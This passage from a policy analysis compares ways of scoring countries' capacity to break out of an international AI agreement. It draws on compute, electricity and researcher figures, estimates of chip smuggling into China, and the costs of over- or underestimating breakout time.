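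Including planned sites would be a serious mistake. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracks projects that use Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips and finds that just under 5 percent of the chips are in place, while roughly 80 percent have only been announced.

The remainders still include some smaller planned sites and omit clusters that Epoch AI has not found, so they could be too high or too low. The gaps in coverage are large. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, fewer than Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI alone, and all the other G7 countries together at 79,000, fewer than the table shows for France. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound.

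The American and Chinese electricity figures come from Keenable, an automatically compiled data site. The other four are rounded approximations, not official statistics. A 25 percent error in any one of them would change only the order of South Korea and the UAE under one of the four formulas.

The counts of people come from the data company Zeki, via Stanford HAI. Zeki counts people with visible AI output, such as research papers or new models, but does not cover China. China's figure is therefore an estimate based on the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2024. China contributed to 41 of them and the United States to 46, so the table gives China 41/46 of the American total.

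Investment is not part of the scores because capital works better as a budget than as a coverage ratio. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading compute cluster of 2026 will cost $5.7 billion. American companies and China each expected to spend many times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. For the other four countries, the evidence is a plan to build at a scale that would cost more than $5.7 billion. Plans are weaker evidence than spending, but they suggest that a government there could afford one cluster.

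### What these figures miss

The compute figures show where chips are, but a government may not control the chips on its territory. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The planned users of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi are American companies and G42, an Emirati firm. If the UAE broke an agreement, it could seize the buildings, but it might lose the engineers, software support and spare parts that keep the chips running. If it could use only a fifth of its 395,000 H100-equivalents, it would have less compute than France.

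Counting installed servers instead of AI chips raises China from 14 percent of the United States total to 63 percent and puts India ahead of France, although most of those servers would be useless for a frontier training run. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists 33.4 million installed servers in the United States, 21.2 million in China, 2.0 million in India and 1.6 million in France.

A country's total electricity supply is a poor guide to how soon a new site can get power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most attractive countries for data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there. Adding a one-year delay drops the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Carnegie estimates that such a delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so it would be worth paying at least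 double the usual American power price to open a year sooner. A breakout forecaster would need to estimate this kind of delay for each country, because annual electricity totals don't include it.

The count of authors and inventors gives everyone equal weight. India has more than eight times as many of them as South Korea, but Stanford HAI's chart of notable AI models released in 2025 lists five from South Korea, one from France and none from India. India also contributed to only 4 of the 100 most-cited papers. A government might also recruit people who now live abroad. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

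### Scores relative to the leading country

The first way to remove the units is to divide each figure by the highest in its column, so the leader gets 1. India's ratios are:

- compute: 42,000 / 12,300,000 = 0.0034
- electricity: 2,000 / 10,580 = 0.189
- researchers: 50,460 / 220,520 = 0.229

With equal weights, the four formulas then give:

- weighted sum: (0.0034 + 0.189 + 0.229) / 3 = 0.140
- geometric mean: the cube root of 0.0034 × 0.189 × 0.229 = 0.053
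- CES at σ = 0.5: 3 / (1/0.0034 + 1/0.189 + 1/0.229) = 0.010
- minimum: 0.0034

The next table gives the results for all six countries, with ranks in brackets. They are calculated from the figures above, not taken from a published ranking.

| Country | Sum | Geometric mean | CES, σ = 0.5 | Minimum | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.809 (1) | 0.753 (1) | 0.691 (1) | 0.427 (1) | Electricity |
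| China | 0.677 (2) | 0.498 (2) | 0.321 (2) | 0.138 (2) | Compute |
| India | 0.140 (3) | 0.053 (3) | 0.010 (6) | 0.003 (6) | Compute |
| France | 0.049 (4) | 0.035 (4) | 0.022 (3) | 0.010 (4) | Compute |
| South Korea | 0.030 (5) | 0.020 (5) | 0.012 (5) | 0.005 (5) | Compute |
| UAE | 0.021 (6) | 0.019 (6) | 0.018 (4) | 0.014 (3) | Researchers |

The United States and China take the top two places under any formula that rewards having more of each input, because each has more of all three inputs than any of the other four countries. Their order is less secure because China has over twice as much electricity as the United States. In the weighted sum, China would rank first if electricity had more than about 46 percent of the weight.

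India and the UAE change rank because their inputs are uneven. Of the lower four countries, India has the most electricity and researchers but the least compute, while the UAE has the most compute but the least electricity and the fewest researchers. France overtakes India when σ falls below about 0.79, which is in the middle of the plausible range for a formula in which every input is necessary. South Korea stays fifth under every formula.

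Changing the weights affects India's rank much less than changing the formula does. In the weighted sum, compute would need about 87 percent of the total weight before any of the other three countries passed India, and the UAE would pass it first. India's compute ratio is so small that even a heavy weight on it takes little from India's lead on the other inputs.

Uneven profiles also matter if countries cooperate. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies could reach the AI frontier by pooling their chips, researchers and data. If India and the UAE did so, their weighted sum would be 0.161, the total of their separate scores. Their minimum would be 0.036, about twice the total of their separate minimums, because India's researchers could use the UAE's chips. Together they would rank third under all four formulas. An inspectorate that used a bottleneck model to score each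 country separately could easily overlook such a pair.

### Scores relative to a project

Electricity is the binding input for the United States in the table of scores, which means only that the United States has less of it than China. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Running all of them at full capacity for a year would take about 260 terawatt-hours, and the United States generates about 17 times that much annually. American developers still struggle to get power, as the long queues for grid connections show, but a comparison with China's national total can't measure that problem.

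A project's needs are a better reference. Suppose that a project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, 130 megawatts and 1,000 researchers. Over a year, 130 megawatts is 1.14 terawatt-hours, and even the UAE generates about 150 times as much. The UAE also has three times as many AI authors and inventors as the project needs researchers. If the forecaster caps each ratio of supply to need at 1, all six countries score 1 for electricity and researchers, so they differ only in compute.

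| Country | Compute coverage before the cap | Sum | Geometric mean | CES, σ = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 123 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| China | 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| UAE | 3.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| France | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| India | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

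All four formulas now rank the countries in the same order. India is last even in the weighted sum, where it ranked third before, and the UAE has moved from last to a tie for first. Changing the reference therefore moved India as far as switching from the sum to the minimum did. The scores still differ, so a forecaster who wants a number for India has to choose between 0.81 and 0.42, but one who only wants to know which countries could attempt the project does not need to choose a formula.

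Most of this change comes from the cap. Without it, the weighted sum would rank countries almost entirely by electricity, because national supplies exceed the project's needs by so much. China's electricity coverage would be about 9,300 and its total score 3,168, compared with 1,437 for the United States. India would be third with 602, and the UAE last with 52. The geometric mean would keep its earlier order, because a new reference level alone never changes that order. A cap can change it because it lowers only the ratios above 1.

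Capping compute can also discard information a forecaster needs, because extra chips can shorten the final run even when extra electricity and researchers may not help. The run of 10^27 FLOP takes 290 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a country could use all its chips for the run at the same efficiency, the run would take 17 days in China, 73 in the UAE, 248 in France, 446 in South Korea and 690 in India. These figures leave out preparation, and no country could really connect every chip it has. Still, China and France are clearly not equally close to breakout, though both score 1.00. To estimate the shortest possible time, the forecaster should cap every input except compute.

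The formulas would disagree again if the project needed ten times as much of every input, which would be 1 million H100-equivalents, 1.3 gigawatts of power and 10,000 researchers.

| Country | Compute coverage | Researcher coverage | Sum | Geometric mean | CES, σ = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| China | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
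| France | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| India | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| UAE | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| South Korea | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

France ranks third under the sum. The UAE ranks third under the other three formulas, but only narrowly under the geometric mean. The UAE is now short of both chips and researchers, and both shortages fully reduce its sum, while France gets full credit for having all the researchers it needs. China is still level with the United States, but its compute would cover only a third of a project that needed 5 million H100-equivalents. An analyst using the same formula can therefore make China look equal to the United States or well behind it by deciding how large a system the agreement forbids.

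### India's third place at Stanford

Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the 2025 scores from Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a weighted index of national AI activity. The United States scored 78.60, China 36.95, India 21.59 and South Korea 17.24. The top three countries rank in the same order as in the weighted sum above, although the two measures use quite different data.

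India owes its place there in large part to people and research. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* credits its fast-growing technology industry and strong talent base. When India came fourth in the previous edition, Stanford's announcement on Business Wire pointed to its strong research and development and to recent improvement in its economy pillar. Those two pillars had just over half the total weight in that edition, while a country with no supercomputers could lose at most 4.6 points for lacking them.

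The same thing happens in the weighted sum of the three inputs. Researchers contribute 54 percent of India's score of 0.140, electricity 45 percent and compute less than 1 percent. If India lost all its AI chips, it would still score 0.139 and rank third. This result doesn't depend on Zeki's generous count of authors and inventors. Measuring talent by share of the most-cited papers instead lowers India's talent ratio from 0.229 to 0.087 and its score to 0.093, which is still nearly twice France's score.

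India's third place is reasonable for Stanford's purpose, since many of India's researchers can rent chips abroad. In a breakout, India would probably lose that access and have to rely on its own 42,000 H100-equivalents.

The gap between Stanford's scores and the weighted sum is larger for the UAE. Stanford HAI ranked it fifth in the 2024 edition, ahead of France in sixth and South Korea in seventh, whereas the sum above puts it behind both. Both methods add weighted scores and so allow the same kind of substitution between inputs, which means the difference must come from the choice of indicators. Stanford includes an economy pillar, where the UAE does well, while the sum above covers only chips, electricity and researchers.

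Recent output gives only a weak test of these rankings. Stanford HAI's chart shows 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one from France. India isn't on the chart, which fits its low minimum better than its third place in the sum. But the UAE, which ranks third under the minimum, isn't on the chart either, and South Korea is third in models despite ranking fifth under every formula relative to the leader. Model counts also depend on what companies choose to release, which reflects their markets and strategies as well as their inputs. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a count of models would also make France look further behind than its companies are.

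### The tests in the FNTV index

Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), a trade-press ranking, goes further than Stanford's by reporting the effect of changing its formula. It ranks 24 economies on six equally weighted scores: governance, utilities, connectivity, AI and compute, productive use of AI, and control over critical systems. China leads with 96.0, followed by South Korea with 94.2. France is ninth with 88.8, just ahead of the United States with 88.7. The UAE is fourteenth with 86.7 and India eighteenth with 72.8.

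The United States ranks low because the index measures how well a country turns AI into production. Factory robots therefore count, while a giant data centre raises only one of the six scores. South Korea has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than any other economy in the comparison. That may be a strong indicator of its future productivity, but the robots would do little to speed up a secret training run.

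The index gives the American rank under four methods:

| Method | Rank of the United States |
|---|---|
| Extra weight on AI and compute | 3 |
| Equal weights | 10 |
| Extra weight on physical infrastructure | 11 |
| Geometric mean | 10 |

Changing the weights moves the United States by up to eight places, but replacing the sum with a geometric mean does not change its rank. Fierce Network describes the geometric mean as a test that penalises a serious weakness in any one area. A geometric mean would have little effect on scores like these in any case, so the unchanged rank does not show that substitution hardly matters.

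When the numbers in a set are fairly close together, its geometric mean is roughly:

geometric mean ≈ average − variance / (2 × average)

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Six invented scores with the American average of 88.7 (98, 95, 92, 88, 82 and 77.2) have a variance of about 52, so the formula gives a loss of 52/177, or 0.3 points. The exact geometric mean is 88.4. A country's neighbours in the ranking would also lose points, so the order can change only if their losses differ.

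Even one quite low score reduces the geometric mean only slightly below the average. If a country scored 60 in one area and 94.4 in the other five, its average would still be 88.7 and its geometric mean would be 87.6. Losing those 1.1 points would move the United States down only one place, behind Norway, if every other country kept its score. By contrast, switching from the sum to the geometric mean cuts India's score by 62 percent. India's three ratios relative to the leading country range from 0.0034 to 0.229, so the highest is 67 times the lowest, compared with 1.6 times in the first example.

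The scores may be bunched because the index compresses differences before it combines them. If each of the six scores has a maximum of 100, China can't average 96.0 with any score below 76. The American score for AI and compute can therefore be at most 1.3 times China's, although the United States has about seven times as much AI compute. That score also covers research, cloud services and chip manufacturing, where China is stronger. The compression may be sensible for a measure of AI economies, but a geometric mean applied afterwards can't penalise a shortage of chips that the scale has already reduced to a few points.

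## How bad data and the cost of error affect the choice

The scores so far were calculated as if every figure were exact, but forecasters work with estimates, some of them poor. An error in one input may change a bottleneck score a lot or not at all, while it changes a weighted index a little unless a cap removes its effect.

### Random errors in the minimum and the mean

Suppose a state truly has half of what it needs of each of the four inputs, as Southland does. Analysts measure each coverage ratio with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1, so about two thirds of their measurements fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

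In an equally weighted mean, the errors partly cancel. The measured score averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.1/√4, or 0.05. The errors don't cancel in the minimum, which is always the input with the most negative error. It is too low unless all four errors are positive, which happens one time in 16. The lowest of four normal draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the centre, so the measured minimum averages about 0.40.

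| Formula | Average measured score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| CES, σ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.07 |

The minimum's bias also grows with the number of inputs. The minimum would average 0.44 with two inputs and 0.35 with ten. An analyst who split talent into several categories could therefore lower a state's score without learning anything new about the state.

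Decision analysts know the reverse of this effect as the optimizer's curse. When people choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high, so the option tends to disappoint them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, report simulations in which the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. The bias in a minimum shrinks in the same way. For two inputs, a formula that Clark published in 1961, restated in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables* (2009), gives its size:

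| True gap between the two ratios | Bias in the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.056 |
| 0.1 | −0.020 |
| 0.2 | −0.005 |
| 0.3 | −0.001 |

With errors of this size, the bias is therefore negligible for Eastland, whose chip ratio is 0.5 below its next lowest, and less than 0.01 for Northland. The bias also disappears if every input has the same error, for example because all the ratios are equal and analysts have misjudged the size of the whole project by one factor. But then averaging doesn't reduce the weighted index's error, and its standard deviation stays at 0.1.

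The forecast divides the planned length of the run by the score, so a score that is too low makes the forecast too long. If only chips and power set the speed of Southland's run, the measured minimum averages 0.44, which turns the planned 290 days into a forecast of about 650 days when the true figure is 580. One remedy is to measure the lowest input again. A second, independent measurement would average 0.50 in this example, because nobody would have selected it for being low.

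Uncertain delivery dates produce a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a state expects its chips, data centre and power connection to arrive after 12 months each, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of two months. A forecaster who uses the averages will predict that training can start after 12 months, but the last of the three will arrive after 13.7 months on average. The chance that all three arrive by month 12 is only one in eight.

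*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls this kind of delay one of the most important reasons to analyse schedule risk. The planning method PERT underestimates completion times when managers enter average task times. According to *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, the error is considerable when parallel paths have similar average lengths and large variances. Simulating the delays corrects it. A forecaster who combines noisy coverage ratios with uncertain delivery dates has both biases and can't assume that they cancel.

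### Undercounting China's chips

Random errors average out over many measurements, but errors caused by concealment usually don't. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. Chips are also China's scarcest input, so undercounting them directly affects its bottleneck score.

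Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that range is 5.5 times the bottom. For Google's own chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million, a ratio of only 1.5.

The smuggling range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI adds up cases from indictments and press investigations, then allows for a detection rate of 10 to 80 percent. It also makes a separate estimate based on the number of Chinese vendors and the volumes they sell. The known cases alone come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies about 1.2 million from those two sources, and a total of 1.5 million to 2.8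 million with smuggled chips included.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts chips from every source and gets a higher total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are abroad, where Chinese companies access them remotely. A state in breakout could lose that access, which would reduce the total to 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from counting different things.

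*How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also reaches 2.8 million, starting from the work that China's chips do. It estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for training and users' queries, then divides by the share of its chips in use at any moment, which it puts at 20 percent. The result would be 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. Because lowering this guess from 30 to 10 percent triples the result, the estimate only weakly confirms the count of chips.

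To see how this range affects a forecast, suppose a forbidden system needs 5 million H100-equivalents for 290 days. Suppose also that China has all the electricity and researchers it needs, and that the index weights the three inputs equally and caps each ratio at 1.

| Estimate of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Bottleneck score | Length of run | Weighted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low smuggling | 1.5 million | 0.30 | 967 days | 0.77 |
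| Epoch AI, median smuggling | 1.9 million | 0.38 | 763 days | 0.79 |
| Epoch AI, high smuggling | 2.8 million | 0.56 | 518 days | 0.85 |
| ChinaTalk, top of supply range | 4.8 million | 0.96 | 302 days | 0.99 |
| ChinaTalk, 10 percent of fleet in use | 5.6 million | 1.00 | 259 days | 1.00 |

Switching from a low to a high estimate of smuggling, with nothing else changed, raises the bottleneck score by 87 percent but the index by only 11 percent. The index changes less because two thirds of its weight is on inputs that China has in abundance. Its steadiness is no advantage here, because the extra chips would shorten the run by almost 15 months. If a project needed only 100,000 H100-equivalents, the dispute over China's chip count would hardly matter, because China has 15 times as many even on the lowest estimate.

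Several estimates of chip smuggling into China have risen as evidence has come in. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that smugglers had probably moved tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and Epoch AI now puts the number for that year at 169,000. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of one case, in which prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

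*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.1 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be 1.1 million to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about twice Epoch AI's median, though the *No Red Flags* figure also covers most of 2026. Part of its evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics, which Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* also finds. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending $0.6 billion. Such gaps may indicate smuggling, but *No Red Flags* points out that the trade category includes ordinary servers.

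A count can also be too high. Some of the allegations may be false, some diverted chips may never have reached China, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have worn out. But a government planning a breakout would have good reason to hide chips and little reason to exaggerate how many it has. A forecaster using a bottleneck model should therefore allow more for an undercount of the binding input than for an overcount.

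### The cost of each mistake

If a forecaster overstates the breakout time, the other parties to an agreement will have less warning than they expect and may inspect too rarely. Understating it leads them to impose unnecessary limits or inspections, and a state that had complied might leave the agreement because it was treated with suspicion.

A weighted average can never be lower than its smallest input, which is the number a bottleneck model uses. With the same data, a weighted index therefore never gives a longer breakout time than a bottleneck model. The weighted index is the safer choice for someone who fears a late warning more than a false alarm.

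The bottleneck model put Eastland's breakout time at 95 months, and the weighted index put it at 27. Suppose a coalition wants three years of warning and would restrict Eastland's chip imports if breakout could come sooner. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Eastland has already traded its surpluses for chips, in which case the index is right, and a 70 percent chance that the bottleneck model is right. Responding late would mean a loss of 10 units for the coalition, which the restrictions would prevent.

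If needless restrictions cost 1 unit, imposing restrictions has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the coalition should act on the weighted index even though it is probably wrong. If needless restrictions would instead push Eastland out of the agreement and cost 5 units, imposing restrictions has an expected cost of 3.5, and the coalition should act on the bottleneck model. The better choice changes when needless restrictions cost about 4.3 units.

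The costs change what the coalition should do, but not the chance that Eastland has the chips. A forecaster who quietly picked the more cautious model would be making the governments' decision for them. The forecaster would do better to give both times and the probability of each, and let the governments weigh the costs. The governments could also find out more before deciding. An inspection that showed for certain whether Eastland had made its trades would be worth up to 0.7 units in the first case and 3 in the second.

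Overestimating a rival can also lead a government to relax the restrictions meant to slow it down. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, attributes this partly to concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make export controls less effective. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 chips, but McGuire calculates that even with 800,000 it would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 could have given China more compute than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029.

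### Reporting the score with its assumptions

A forecaster can publish scores for a range of σ instead of choosing one value. In the nested formula, Eastland's score varies from 0.20 to 0.50 between the two main estimates of σ, while Southland's stays at 0.50. Readers can then see that Southland is level or ahead over almost the whole range, and that Eastland's score is very uncertain.

Varying σ cannot correct a poor measure of an input. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with 2 million H100-equivalents each. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, tightly connected in a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million, mostly older or weaker, and only 50,000 of the best, scattered over several clusters. ChinaTalk argues that Huaweiopolis could not train the next generation of frontier models, because its chips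 would spend too much time idle until data arrived from memory or other chips. Yet every formula in the CES family would give the two countries the same score if they also had equal power and talent.

Printing the binding input beside each score, as in "Eastland, 0.2, chips", shows inspectors what to watch and readers which figure to check first.

However, the label can be wrong when inputs are close together. With the random errors described above, analysts would correctly name power as Northland's binding input about 90 percent of the time, but for Southland they would name one of the four inputs at random. Errors in other inputs can be larger. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count is over 24 gigawatts, far more than the 6.5 gigawatts that 5 million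 H100-equivalents would need. If capacity were a fifteenth of that count, or 1.6 gigawatts, data centres would be scarcer than chips on most of the estimates above.

*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes two kinds of test for country rankings based on composite indicators. Uncertainty analysis varies doubtful choices, such as the data, weights and formula, all together and records how the scores and ranks change. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of the variation comes from each choice.

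A small version for Eastland needs only four scores, one for each combination of method and chip count. The analyst is unsure whether to use the equally weighted sum or the minimum, and whether Eastland has 20,000 chips or 50,000.

| Formula | 20,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.775 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, the choice of formula accounts for 76 percent of the variance in the score and the chip count for 18 percent. The other 6 percent comes from their interaction, because the chip count matters more under the minimum formula. This analyst would learn more by finding out whether Eastland can substitute other inputs for chips than by counting the chips again. A wider range of chip counts could change that conclusion.

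The same kind of test can show whether the weights have the effect their designer intended. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli 2011) finds that in most composite indicators, the declared weights differ substantially from the variables' actual importance. In the six-country comparison for a small project, for example, two thirds of the weight in the sum had no effect on the ranking.

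Deriving the weights from the data still requires judgement. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) find that subjective decisions remain even in data envelopment analysis, a method that can give each country the weights most favourable to it. The method would also suit a breakout estimate badly because, with no limits on the weights, Eastland could get a perfect score by putting all of its weight on electricity.

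Sensitivity analysis covers only the alternatives the analyst thinks to include. The two nuclear indices left out the ability to make bomb material, and changing the weights would not have fixed that. If every version of an AI index omits something the project needs, such as engineers who have managed a very large training run, the versions may give similar estimates and all be wrong.
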